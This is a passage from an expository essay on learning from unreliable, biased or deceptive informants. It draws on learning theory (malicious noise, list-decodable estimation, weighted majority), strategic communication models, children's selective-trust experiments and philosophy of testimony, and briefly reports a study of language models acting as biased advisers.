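A simplified version of their proof shows where this comes from. Suppose a learner knows which species in the wood are edible, except for one that makes up a ninth of the mushrooms. If η = 0.1, about 900 of her first 1,000 examples are genuine, and about 100 of those show this species with the right label. The adversary uses his 100 or so examples to show the same species with the wrong label. She now has about 100 examples labelled edible and 100 labelled poisonous. She would see the same thing whichever was true, and more examples wouldn't break the tie. If she has to settle on one answer, in one of the two cases she will be wrong about a ninth of all the mushrooms, an error rate of about 0.111.

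If chance had reversed a tenth of the labels instead, she would have seen the species about 111 times, with about 100 right labels and 11 wrong ones, and the right answer would have been obvious. The adversary corrupts no more examples than chance does, but he uses them all to mislead her about this one species. A frequency of one ninth is the worst case for her. If the species were more common, the genuine labels would outnumber his, and if it were rarer, her mistake would matter less.

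The adversary is powerful because he can choose what to lie about. Diochnos shows that if the adversary can only change the labels of examples given to him at random, he does no more harm than random noise. He would then get only about a tenth of the examples of any species, and the right label would still be the most common.

The learner can halve the damage by tossing a coin each time she finds the doubtful species. She will then be wrong about half of those mushrooms, which is 0.056 of the total, whichever case she is in. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no method can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η), but with a reasonable number of examples they could only reduce it to six sevenths of η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, April 2026) gave a method that comes as close to half as the learner likes, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion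 to the VC dimension.

Blanc compares randomised predictions to weather forecasts, which are more useful when they give a probability. Similarly, a learner who knows the mushroom has an even chance of being poisonous can leave it alone. Randomising matters most when one kind of item is common, like the species in this example. Blanc shows how to turn randomised predictions into fixed ones with about the same error when no single item comes up often.

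A stronger adversary gets to see all the examples before he decides which to corrupt. Learning theorists call this nasty noise. In this table, the adversary corrupts about a tenth of the examples, or chance reverses a tenth of the labels:

| Where the errors come from | Lowest error with fixed predictions | Lowest error with randomised predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random label reversals | close to 0 | close to 0 |
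| Malicious noise | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Nasty noise | 0.200 | 0.150 |

If the learner knows how common each kind of item is, Blanc's randomised predictions reduce the last figure to 0.1. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to learn from an adversary's interference. When the same item appears with both labels, the adversary must have produced at least one of them, and this can reveal something about what he is doing. A learner who lets the two labels cancel out loses that evidence.

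Shafto and colleagues group random and malicious people together, but the difference matters when labels are false, because more data can overcome random noise but not malicious noise. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that, as the noise rate approaches the highest rate the learner's accuracy target allows, halving the gap between the two rates eventually quadruples the minimum number of examples she needs.

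Kearns and Li also found that a learner is far more vulnerable to malicious noise if she sees only positive examples, meaning items that are supposed to satisfy the rule. Suppose the rule requires some of 100 yes-or-no features to have particular values, and she wants an error rate below 10 per cent. With only positive examples, she can tolerate malicious noise in only about one example in a thousand. Negative examples would give her another way to find out that something is wrong.

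### When most of the data are false

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) show in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that learning is possible even when liars outnumber honest people, provided the learner can accept a short list of answers instead of one. They assume that a share α of the data is genuine and make no assumptions about the rest, which an adversary may have designed.

A buyer who wants to know the usual price of a certain kind of rug might collect 1,000 quotes. A quarter of them come from honest sellers, whose quotes scatter around the true price by an amount she knows. The other sellers could work together to fool her by forming three groups of 250, each perfectly imitating the honest sellers but around a different, higher price. She would then see four clusters that differ only in price, and could not tell which was genuine.

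But the liars can't create many more clusters than this. A believable cluster needs about 250 quotes, and clusters that are far apart can't share them, so she ends up with a list of about four prices. If the liars scatter their quotes widely, they don't form a believable cluster, and if they stay close to the honest quotes, they hardly change the average. Charikar and colleagues say their result holds because false data that would badly distort the answer also look different from the genuine data.

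To choose from her list, the buyer needs a few reliable facts, such as a receipt from a friend who bought a rug at a fair price. The number of verified examples she needs is roughly proportional to log m, where m is the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only about doubles it. If the list has four well-separated prices, one receipt might be enough. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and suggest it for large data sets from paid online workers, where it would cost too much to check all the data but not a small part of it.

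A short list can be imprecise, especially when the learner wants to estimate many quantities at once. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, worked out what more precision costs when the genuine data follow a bell curve in every direction. To be sure that one candidate is within a distance ε of the truth, the list must have a length of about

exp(C log²(1/α) / ε²),

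where C is a constant. If the learner wants half the error, the new list is about as long as the old one raised to the fourth power. However, its length doesn't depend on how many quantities she is estimating, and neither does the number of verified examples needed to choose from it. With verified examples alone, she would need more of them for every quantity she added. A large amount of mostly false data can therefore save her a lot of checking.

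*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the idea to threshold rules like those of the dial. The learner can still learn the rule when most of the workers labeling the items are adversaries, as long as the other workers are right more often than wrong about each item and the learner can verify a few answers.

The method still requires the learner to trust that at least a share α of her data is genuine, and that genuine data has a recognisable shape. She doesn't have to know which of her informants are honest. But Charikar and colleagues note that the untrusted data can't help her if she assumes nothing about it.

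### A deceiver at the two-button box

The two-button box is a simple way to compare trust with suspicion. Shafto and colleagues mention that their framework can also describe people who deceive, but this example has no deceiver. We can add one by changing Bob's goal. Suppose he has to turn on the light but wants the learner to stay confused, so he presses both buttons whenever that works.

This Bob presses both buttons with probability 1, whether the light needs A, B or both. The action likelihood therefore cancels, and a learner who knows his strategy gives each of the three hypotheses a probability of 1/3, just as if he had acted at random. He can't make her give the correct hypothesis a lower probability than that, because the light did come on and he can't make an ineffective button work.

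A learner who assumes that the person pressing both buttons is teaching her will reason that he would have pressed only one if one had been enough. After working through all the rounds of this reasoning, she is certain that the light needs both buttons. If the possible explanations were equally likely to begin with, she is right one time in three.

The suspicious learner can't do better than one in three either if she has to guess, but she knows she is guessing. She would try a button herself if she could, while the trusting learner would see no point. If the trusting learner did press A and the light came on, none of the hypotheses she still believed in could explain it, and she would have to reconsider what she assumed about Bob.

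Most learners are somewhere in between. If there is a probability q that Bob is this deceiver, and otherwise he is a perfect teacher, the probability that the light needs both buttons is

1 / (1 + 2q).

A 10 per cent chance of deception reduces it from 1 to 0.83, and a 50 per cent chance to 0.5. The learner also reached 0.5 in the original example, by assuming only that Bob knew how the box worked and wanted the light on.

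### Advice from someone who wants a little more

Informants often share most of the learner's interests but want her to lean in one direction, and few want her to be as wrong as possible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studied how much an informant with partly shared interests can convey when lying carries no direct penalty and nobody can check what the informant says.

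Suppose a charity is deciding how many sacks of flour to send to a village. The village needs between 0 and 100 sacks, with every amount equally likely, and only the village head knows how many. The charity wants to send exactly what the village needs, but the head wants five sacks more than that. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the number of sacks sent and the number they want. The head's bias is five sacks out of 100, or 1/20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

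If the charity believed whatever number he gave, he would add five. If it subtracted five to compensate, he would add ten, and so on. Exact numbers can't survive this, but rough categories can. Crawford and Sobel found that the informant ends up reporting only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the calculation for this case, in which the village head can send three distinguishable messages:

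| What he says | What the village needs | What the charity sends |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 13.3 sacks | 6.7 |
| "Some" | 13.3 to 46.7 sacks | 30 |
| "A lot" | 46.7 to 100 sacks | 73.3 |

He has no reason to lie about these categories, because they are too coarse for a small exaggeration and he doesn't want a large one. If the village needs 20 sacks, he would like 25. Saying "some" gets him 30, which is close, while "a lot" would get him 73.

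At the boundary between two categories, he must find both deliveries equally good, or he would move the boundary. If the village needs 46.7 sacks, he wants 51.7, which is exactly halfway between 30 and 73.3. Because he always wants a bit more than the village needs, this works only if each range is wider than the one below it, by four times his bias. Here that is 20 sacks. With a fourth category, the lowest range would have to be less than zero sacks wide, so three is the maximum. In general, with a bias of b on the scale from 0 to 1, j messages are possible only if

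b < 1 / (2j(j − 1)).

| His bias, in sacks | Most messages he can use | The charity's typical error, in sacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 25 or more | none that convey anything | 28.9 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared miss. A bias of only 1 per cent of the range limits the village head to seven categories, and at a quarter of the range the learner can learn nothing from what he says.

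He also loses from the charity's caution. If he could bind himself to tell the exact truth, he would always get five sacks fewer than he wanted, an average squared miss of 25. With three categories, the average is about 184. By this measure, each side loses about a fifth of the benefit of his knowledge because he wants a little more flour.

These figures describe the most informative conversation that can last. A conversation in which the charity ignores him, and he therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful, can also last, even when his bias is zero. Shared interests aren't enough for two people to communicate, because the learner must also expect the words to mean something. Crawford and Sobel's general theorem on these categories still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the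 original proof and replaced it.

An informant's bias can depend on other things the learner finds out. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who knows how ready local suppliers are and advises headquarters on how much to expand. She gains from running a larger division, especially when demand is high, so a public report of strong demand improves the company's forecast but makes her advice less believable. In their main example, the manager can make five distinctions after a full report of weak demand and none after a full report of strong demand. The company does better with a deliberately vaguer study, after which she can make either four or two.

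Real informants usually reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, note that people in laboratory versions of this game say less as their interests diverge, but often tell the other player more than the best equilibrium allows. The researchers had eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the informant, and told each one the true number and its own bias. At a bias of 0.12, the theory allows only two messages, which would convey about 18 per cent of the information about the true number. Excluding one model that often ignored the required format, the models conveyed about 82 per cent.

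Most of the time, the models reported the truth plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, so this exaggeration gains the informant nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how many categories the theory allows, the four newer models reported a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. They could work out the strategy but didn't use it without the hint. A charity that assumed its informants were perfect strategists would discard useful information from informants who behaved like these models. Each game had only one round, though, so the results don't show what the models would do once they saw a listener correcting for their exaggeration.

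### When interests are opposed

When the informant gains exactly as much as the learner loses, she can learn nothing useful from what he says. Suppose only one of two cafés is good, with equal odds for each, and a rival knows which one it is and wants her to go to the bad one. If he always named the bad café, she would learn to go to the other, and if he usually named the good one, she would learn to follow his advice. To keep her from using his answers, he has to choose them in a way that doesn't depend on which café is good, for example by tossing a coin or always naming the same one.

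The same argument applies to any decision. Suppose an adviser wants the learner to do as badly as possible. If she understands what he is doing, his advice can't leave her worse off than her own best guess, because she can ignore it. He can also keep her from doing any better than that guess by saying the same thing whatever the truth is, so he will never settle for advice that helps her more. Pure conflict therefore produces no useful talk. A consistent liar does convey a full bit, because he sticks to his lie even after she has learned to reverse it, while someone who wanted to defeat her would stop.

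An informant's words can be uninformative even if he wishes the learner no harm. A seller who always wants her to buy as much as possible may be happy for her to enjoy what she buys. But if one description led her to buy more than another, he would use it for everything he sold, and she would learn nothing about the goods from it. The village head's words kept some meaning because there was an amount of flour he would have considered too much.

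This changes when the informant can withhold evidence but can't fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts research on communication in which lying carries no direct penalty with a tradition in economics, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, that assumes informants can hide information but can't lie. Suppose an inspector has given a seller's goods a grade from 1 to 5, and the seller can show the certificate or hide it. A seller with a 5 shows it. A buyer who sees no certificate can therefore conclude that the grade is at most 4, so a seller with a 4 does better to show his too. The same reasoning then applies to a 3 and a 2, so a buyer who sees no certificate can conclude that the grade is 1.

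The buyer learns the grade from a seller who cares only about the sale. She interprets his silence much as a pupil interprets a teacher's stopping after one demonstration, but she relies on his self-interest instead of his helpfulness. This works only if she knows that he has a certificate. If some sellers were never inspected, a seller with a poor grade can pretend to be one of them.

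## Working out whom to trust

A learner seldom knows in advance whether she is talking to a teacher, a guesser or a liar. But she can judge people by what they say about things she already knows or can check later, and use that judgement to decide which of their other claims to believe.

### Inferring knowledge and intent together

In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto and colleagues combine these steps in one calculation. Someone tells a child the name of an object. The child considers every combination of h, the right name, k, whether the informant knows it, and m, whether he means well:

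P(h, k, m | label) ∝ P(label | h, k, m) P(h) P(k) P(m).

If the object is a spoon, she already knows h, so she can learn only about k and m from the label. If the object is new to her, she has to infer all three at once.

*Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) uses a simple case with four possible names for each object. An informant who knows the name is always right if he means well and always wrong if he wants to mislead. An informant who doesn't know the name is right a quarter of the time whatever his motives, because even a liar sometimes says the right name by accident when his own belief is false.

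Suppose the child thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the informant is knowledgeable and a 0.6 probability that he is helpful. She assumes for now that neither trait changes from one object to the next. She then hears him name some familiar objects.

| What she has heard | P(he is knowledgeable) | P(he is helpful) | P(his next label is right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
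| One right label | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| One wrong label | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Four right labels | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Four wrong labels | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

After he gives one wrong label, she thinks he probably doesn't know the names. After four, she thinks he probably does know them and suspects he is lying, because someone guessing would have had about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one right.

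This version handles mixed records poorly. Anyone who gives both right and wrong labels must be ignorant, even if he was right 99 times out of 100, because a knowledgeable helper is never wrong and a knowledgeable liar is never right. The full model avoids this by letting informants vary in how often they are knowledgeable and how often they are helpful, from never to always. The child estimates both from an informant's record, starting from her expectations about people in general.

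### What preschoolers do with a track record

*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) describes three experiments, with 119 children in total, that tested whether children use this kind of evidence. In the first, preschoolers heard two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then gave different names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds favoured the name from the accurate speaker, while three-year-olds showed no reliable preference. In the second experiment, one speaker was ignorant instead of wrong, and both age groups preferred the one who knew.

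Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how often the speakers were wrong. In their films, two women in different coloured shirts each named four familiar objects, such as a brush or a shoe, and then disagreed about the names of four strange ones, such as part of a garden sprinkler. Twenty children of each age saw three pairs of women with different records of accuracy. The table shows how often the children accepted the more accurate woman's name for a strange object. It also shows the predictions for two learners who use the simple version above and choose between the women in proportion to each woman's chance of being right. One learner considers both knowledge and intent, and the other assumes that everyone is helpful.

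| Familiar objects named correctly | Three-year-olds | Learner who considers knowledge only | Four-year-olds | Learner who considers knowledge and intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| 4 against 1 | 68% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 74% |

The two learners differ in the last row, where one woman makes one mistake and the other makes four. For a learner who assumes everyone is helpful, a single mistake proves that a woman doesn't know the names, and further mistakes prove nothing more. Some of the younger children objected that neither woman was very good at answering. A learner who considers intent still prefers the woman with one mistake, because the other seems to be getting the names wrong on purpose.

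Four-year-olds might also just count mistakes, without wondering about anyone's motives. In a second experiment with 57 children, one woman was right three times and the other once. The simple version of the model predicts no preference, but the four-year-olds accepted the more accurate woman's names more often than chance. They showed no preference when they had to choose whom to ask. Counting mistakes would explain why they accepted her names more often, and so would the full model, which predicts at most a weak preference here.

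Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether the children understood false beliefs, by asking what someone else would expect to find in a crayon box that really held candles. Eighteen children got every question wrong, yet as a group they still favoured the woman who had made no mistakes. Children may therefore be able to track who is reliable before they can explain why someone is wrong. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) argue in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust* that preschoolers do reason about minds when they choose whom to trust, using a causal understanding of how knowledge relates to action.

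Better evidence that children consider intent comes from a 2009 experiment by Mascaro and Sperber, one of four that Shafto and colleagues used to test their model. A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and pointed to one. At first, all the four-year-olds followed his advice. After the experimenter warned them that the puppet was a "big liar", about 77 per cent chose the other cup. The puppet had clearly seen where the sweet was, so a learner who considered only his knowledge would have kept following his advice, as three-year-olds did.

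### Why three-year-olds are more trusting

Shafto and colleagues explain this difference by what children expect of other people. Their model fitted four-year-olds' answers best when it assumed that the children began with a mild expectation that people are helpful, 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. For three-year-olds, the best value was 0.9, and the model also assumed that they needed more evidence to change their minds. Eaves and Shafto report an earlier comparison in which a model that considered only knowledge fitted three-year-olds better, while a model that considered both knowledge and helpfulness fitted four-year-olds better. The two accounts of three-year-olds are similar, because a child who is almost certain that everyone means well only needs to judge what people know.

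The 2012 calculation couldn't rule out the alternative explanation that older children are just better at tracking who knows things, because when the researchers fitted the younger children's answers, they varied only the value for helpfulness and kept the expectation about knowledge fixed. They also say that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar".

Eaves and Shafto also fitted the model to 24 sets of results from 11 studies, with participants from eight months old to adults. Expectations about helpfulness changed clearly with age, but expectations about knowledge didn't. This test was fairer because all the expectations could vary this time. But they fitted four numbers separately to each set of results, and some sets contained only one or two percentages, so a good fit was easy to get.

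A general belief in people's goodwill does not easily explain one of the 11 studies. In 1999 Couillard and Woodward had an adult hide a sticker under one of two cups and point to the empty one, ten times in a row. Younger three-year-olds kept choosing the empty cup, but they did far better when the adult put a marker on it instead of pointing. If they had just thought that the adult was helpful, they should have trusted the marker too. They may have learned to trust pointing in particular, since people who point things out to small children are rarely trying to trick them.

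In another 2009 study, children preferred to ask their own preschool teacher rather than a stranger about a new object. Their past experience with her works like a long record of correct answers, so it should take several mistakes to outweigh it. But after she misnamed some familiar objects, five-year-olds lost trust in her more sharply than Eaves and Shafto's model predicts.

### How well the findings hold up

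The basic result has been fairly easy to reproduce. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) tested 72 four-year-olds with one speaker who had a native accent and another who had a foreign one. The children preferred the more accurate speaker whatever her accent, whether the two speakers were right 100 and 0 per cent of the time or 75 and 25 per cent.

Children may still remember what an unreliable speaker taught them. *The effect of speaker reliability on word learning in children* (Gangopadhyay and Peters, 2025) reports an online replication with 20 children aged four to six. Seventeen of them correctly identified which speaker had given the right names. The two speakers then gave the same new objects different names, and the children had to find the object that went with each name. They were right 55 per cent of the time for the reliable speaker's words and 61 per cent for the unreliable speaker's,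 not a significant difference, where chance was 50 per cent. The researchers never asked the children which name was correct, so a child could remember that one speaker called the object a "peem" while doubting that it was one.

*Living in a digital ecology* (2025), however, found that three- and four-year-olds trusted robots and voice assistants according to their past accuracy, but generally trusted humans even after the humans had been wrong. This fits the idea that young children expect people to be helpful. It also suggests that children can prefer the more accurate of two informants and still trust the other a good deal. Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, point out that children rarely have to choose between two informants in daily life. Usually one person tells them something, and they have to decide whether to believe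 it.

### Noticing what a teacher left out

An informant who says only true things can still mislead by omission, as the experimenter in the museum did when she showed only one of the toy's four functions. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) tested whether children think less of a teacher who does this. Six- and seven-year-olds first found out everything a toy could do, then watched a puppet teacher show another puppet one of its functions. The demonstration was always the same, but for some children the toy had only that function, while for others it had three more. Children rated the teacher lower when he had left functions out. In a second experiment, six-year-olds who had seen him do this also explored his next toy more widely.

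*Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) reports a large difference in ratings, about 1.1 standard deviations. The difference appeared again in 28 children of the same age, who watched videos and rated both kinds of teacher from 0 to 20. Children of four and five distinguished the teachers only if they saw the complete lesson first. Those who saw the incomplete lesson first seem to have had trouble imagining a better one. When four-year-olds saw both teachers and then had to choose, they preferred the one who had shown everything.

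Children can therefore draw conclusions from a teacher's silence before they can reliably criticise a teacher for a misleading silence. Even the older children could judge the teacher only because they already knew the toy.

Omissions aren't always the teacher's fault. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, modelled how an observer might take account of this. In their model, a teacher who knows certain functions of a gadget chooses which to demonstrate by a form of softmax choice:

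P(demonstrations) ∝ exp(α × value to the learner − cost to the teacher).

A good teacher has a high α, and an indifferent one has an α of 0 and mostly avoids effort. Suppose a function is worth 3 to the learner and costs 1 to demonstrate. An indifferent teacher leaves it out 73 per cent of the time and a teacher with α = 1 leaves it out 12 per cent of the time, so the indifferent teacher is about six times as likely to omit it. But if the teacher never knew about the function, the omission is not evidence about α.

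The researchers showed 1,024 adults cartoons of a man teaching someone about a gadget that could tell the time, report the weather, say hello and beep. The 15 versions differed in what he knew and what he taught. People rated him lower for teaching two functions if he knew all four than if he knew only those two. They also cared more about the weather report than the beep, but only when he had left something out. The model, with two parameters fitted to the data, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in average ratings between versions. It describes observers who know exactly what the teacher knows, whereas real pupils often have to guess.

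### A method that needs no goodwill

A learner can sometimes do well without any theory of what her informants know or want. Suppose that every morning 1,000 advisers each tell her whether a new mushroom is edible, and every evening a laboratory tells her the answer. One adviser is always right, but she doesn't know which. The others may be guessing, lying or plotting against her.

She can keep a list of the advisers who have never been wrong and follow the majority of them each morning. If the majority is wrong, she crosses off at least half the list that evening. With N advisers, she can therefore make at most log₂ N mistakes, however many years she goes on. For 1,000 advisers, log₂ N is just under 10, so she makes at most nine mistakes. Learning theorists call this the halving algorithm.

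It needs one perfect adviser, since otherwise she might cross everyone off. In the weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1989, she halves an adviser's vote after each mistake instead of removing him. If M is her number of mistakes and m is the number made by the best adviser, then

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

The formula follows from how the total weight changes. Whenever she is wrong, advisers with at least half of the total weight were wrong too. Their weights are halved, so the total falls by at least a quarter. The best adviser, after m mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Solving for M, the number of mistakes she makes, gives the formula. If the best of 1,000 advisers makes ten mistakes, she makes at most 48. She can bring the number multiplying m in the formula close to 1 by choosing an adviser at random in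 proportion to the weights and reducing the weights more gently.

These guarantees hold even against advisers who know her method, because she relies on the laboratory instead of on her advisers' motives. Without the laboratory, the guarantees disappear, so they are consistent with the claim that it is very hard to learn from malicious people. Suppose there are two advisers who always disagree, and one of them is always right. She hears the same things whichever one it is. If she follows the first adviser on 70 per cent of days and the second is the reliable one, she will be wrong on 70 per cent of days. No method can guarantee that she makes fewer mistakes than she would by tossing a coin, or that she eventually stops making them.

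Whether partial feedback is enough depends on how she gets it. If the laboratory tests one mushroom in ten, chosen at random after the advisers have spoken, she will make at most about 90 mistakes on average, because she catches one in ten. The tests lose their value if the advisers know in advance which mushrooms will be tested, since they can be honest about only those. If she can only find out by eating the mushroom, she never discovers when her advisers have wrongly called one poisonous, because she leaves it alone. Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting, and the usual answer is to take an occasional bite against advice, which is dangerous when the food may be a poisonous mushroom.

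The children in the naming experiments had feedback only on objects they already knew. To trust the accurate speaker about a sprinkler part, they had to assume that someone who is right about spoons will be right about other things too. The halving algorithm doesn't justify this assumption, but Shafto and colleagues build it into their model by giving each informant lasting tendencies.

### When agreement replaces feedback

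Agreement among advisers can replace some of the missing feedback. In another 2009 experiment, four people were asked to point to the object with an unfamiliar name, and three of them always agreed. Preschoolers tended to side with the three. Eaves and Shafto show why this is reasonable. If three people each point at random to one of three objects, without copying one another, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 9, and the chance that they do so four times in a row is 1 in 6,561.

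With three independent advisers and many yes-or-no questions, the learner can estimate how accurate each adviser is from how often they agree. Suppose the first and second agree 74 per cent of the time, the first and third 66 per cent, and the second and third 62 per cent. If each adviser is equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no, these figures fit accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent.

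The same rates of agreement fit accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent just as well, because the three advisers would agree exactly as often if they all reversed every answer. The learner can't work out which case she is in by observing more agreement. She has to check an answer herself or assume that people are right more often than wrong.

### Whether trust needs a reason

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether trust in what other people say has to come from experience. In his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume held that testimony is evidence like any other, and that we should believe witnesses only because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they are told. If trust came from experience, he argued, it would be weakest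 in children and grow with age, but it is strongest in children, and experience teaches them to limit it.

The experiments support Reid's description of how trust develops, at least between the ages of three and four. They don't show whether the younger children's trust is justified. In Bayesian terms, Reid defends a high starting probability that people are honest and competent, while Hume asks what justifies that probability.

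C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), argued that nobody could carry out Hume's programme. Most people have never checked more than a tiny part of what others have told them. They can't rely on humanity's shared experience either, because they know about that mostly from other people's reports. In the naming experiments, for example, a child can catch a speaker who calls a spoon a duck only because somebody once told her what a spoon is called. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children’s selective trust*, note that a beginner can't check this kind of conventional knowledge for herself. The child is therefore testing one informant against earlier ones rather than against independent facts.

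Elizabeth Fricker answered in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a listener only has to judge whether this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, not justify trust in testimony as a whole. The listener can use everything she already believes, including what she learned from others. Fricker allows that small children trust without such checks, but thinks that adults should keep watching for signs that something is wrong. Her view resembles the joint model, in which a learner starts with some trust and revises it for each person. Fricker's position leaves Coady's question about the starting point largely unanswered.

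### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson seemed to offer a reason for starting with trust. He imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know. She hears a man say "ruka" whenever it starts to rain. She would naturally take this to mean "it's raining", but that assumes he believes it is raining when it is. If he might believe anything at all, "ruka" could just as well mean "the sun is shining", and he could be wrong every time he says it. To work out what people mean, she has to assume that most of their beliefs are true and that those beliefs are coherent enough to count as rational. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson wrote in 1974 that charity "is forced on us".

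As with the three advisers, the evidence is consistent with people being mostly right or mostly wrong, and the learner has to assume they are mostly right to learn anything. Davidson also claims that they couldn't be mostly wrong, because nothing would then make their beliefs count as beliefs about the weather. Coady similarly argued that if visitors found a community whose apparent statements never matched the facts, they would have no grounds for thinking that its members were making statements.

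Even if Davidson's principle of charity is right, and an interpreter should expect most of a speaker's beliefs to be true, that doesn't give her much reason to trust a particular speaker. Most of anyone's beliefs are too ordinary for people to tell each other, such as that rivers are wet and goats have legs. If she wants to learn about the 50 mushrooms in the wood, a man with 10,000 of these ordinary beliefs could be wrong about every mushroom and still be right about more than 99 per cent of things.

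The argument also concerns what people believe, and liars don't say what they believe. Davidson took sincerity for granted by assuming that the interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker holds true. Once she knows the language, she can understand a man who tells her that a rotten bridge is safe. His lie works only because "safe" has its usual meaning, and he can tell it only because he knows the bridge is rotten. Charity supports presuming that he is competent in ordinary matters, which in the joint model would raise P(k) and leave P(m) unchanged.

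### Vigilance and gullibility

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people can take a middle course between trusting by default and demanding reasons. If listeners usually lost by listening, they would eventually stop, and speakers would have no reason to talk. Communication can therefore last only if listeners have some way of filtering what they hear. Sperber and colleagues compare listening to walking down a busy street, where people trust others not to bump into them but still watch everyone a little, and pay more attention when someone moves oddly. Listeners similarly monitor the source and check whether the claim fits what they already believe.

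Vigilance is different from suspicion. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) distinguishes between how well someone can tell good claims from bad ones and how readily they believe claims in general. Suppose a person hears 80 true claims and 20 false ones. If she believes them all, a fifth of her new beliefs are false. If she becomes more suspicious and rejects half of the claims at random, a fifth of her new beliefs are still false, and she has missed 40 true claims. If she gets better at telling them apart, she might accept 72 of the true claims and 4 of the false ones, and about one in twenty of her new beliefs would be false.

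Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has used this account to argue that people are much less gullible than psychologists often suppose. In experiments from the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements such as "a monishna is a star" and told them which were false. People who were distracted at the time later tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe whatever they understand, and reject it only with further effort. Mercier replies that the participants neither knew nor cared what a monishna was, so they had nothing to check the statement against. Kubsch notes that when readers do have relevant knowledge, claims that contradict it slow them down, even if their task is to ignore the contradiction.

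Mercier also distinguishes going along with people from believing them. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, participants judging the lengths of lines repeated a group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time, and many later said they had known it was wrong. Eaves and Shafto describe a version with preschoolers. Some children agreed with a group that a shorter line was the longest, but when they had to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they used the one that was really longest.

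His case is weaker when listeners have neither background knowledge nor the speaker's track record. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo found that people watching strangers can tell lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. A speaker can also imitate the signs of competence. Kubsch argues that chatbots do this unintentionally, since their confident, fluent prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is correct.

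Mercier thinks the more common mistake is to reject good information, and the joint inference shows how this can happen to a reasonable listener. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a speaker is an expert who is right nine times out of ten, and a 20 per cent chance that he is only guessing. He then makes a claim that she had thought only 1 per cent likely. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the claim rises to only about 4 per cent, while her confidence that he is an expert falls from 80 to 46 per cent. If the claim is true, she has rejected it and also become less likely to believe him next time. He can do better by giving her an argument she can check, because then she doesn't have to take his word for it.

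## When the people observed are copying one another

If three people point to the same object, their agreement is strong evidence only if each of them decided separately. If the second and third followed the first, the learner has evidence of only one person's judgment. Sensible people with good intentions often follow others, because copying is usually a good way to choose.

### A queue outside two cafés

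*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how quickly copying can stop a crowd from learning. Suppose one of two cafés, Alba's or Bruno's, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. People choose between them one at a time. Each person has a private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see where everyone before them went, but not what tips those people had. Anyone who finds the two cafés equally promising tosses a coin.

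The first person follows her tip and goes to Alba's. The second can work out what her tip was. If his own tip also favours Alba's, he goes there too, and if it favours Bruno's, the two tips cancel and he tosses a coin. The probability that both of them go to Alba's is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if Alba's is better, and

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if Bruno's is better.

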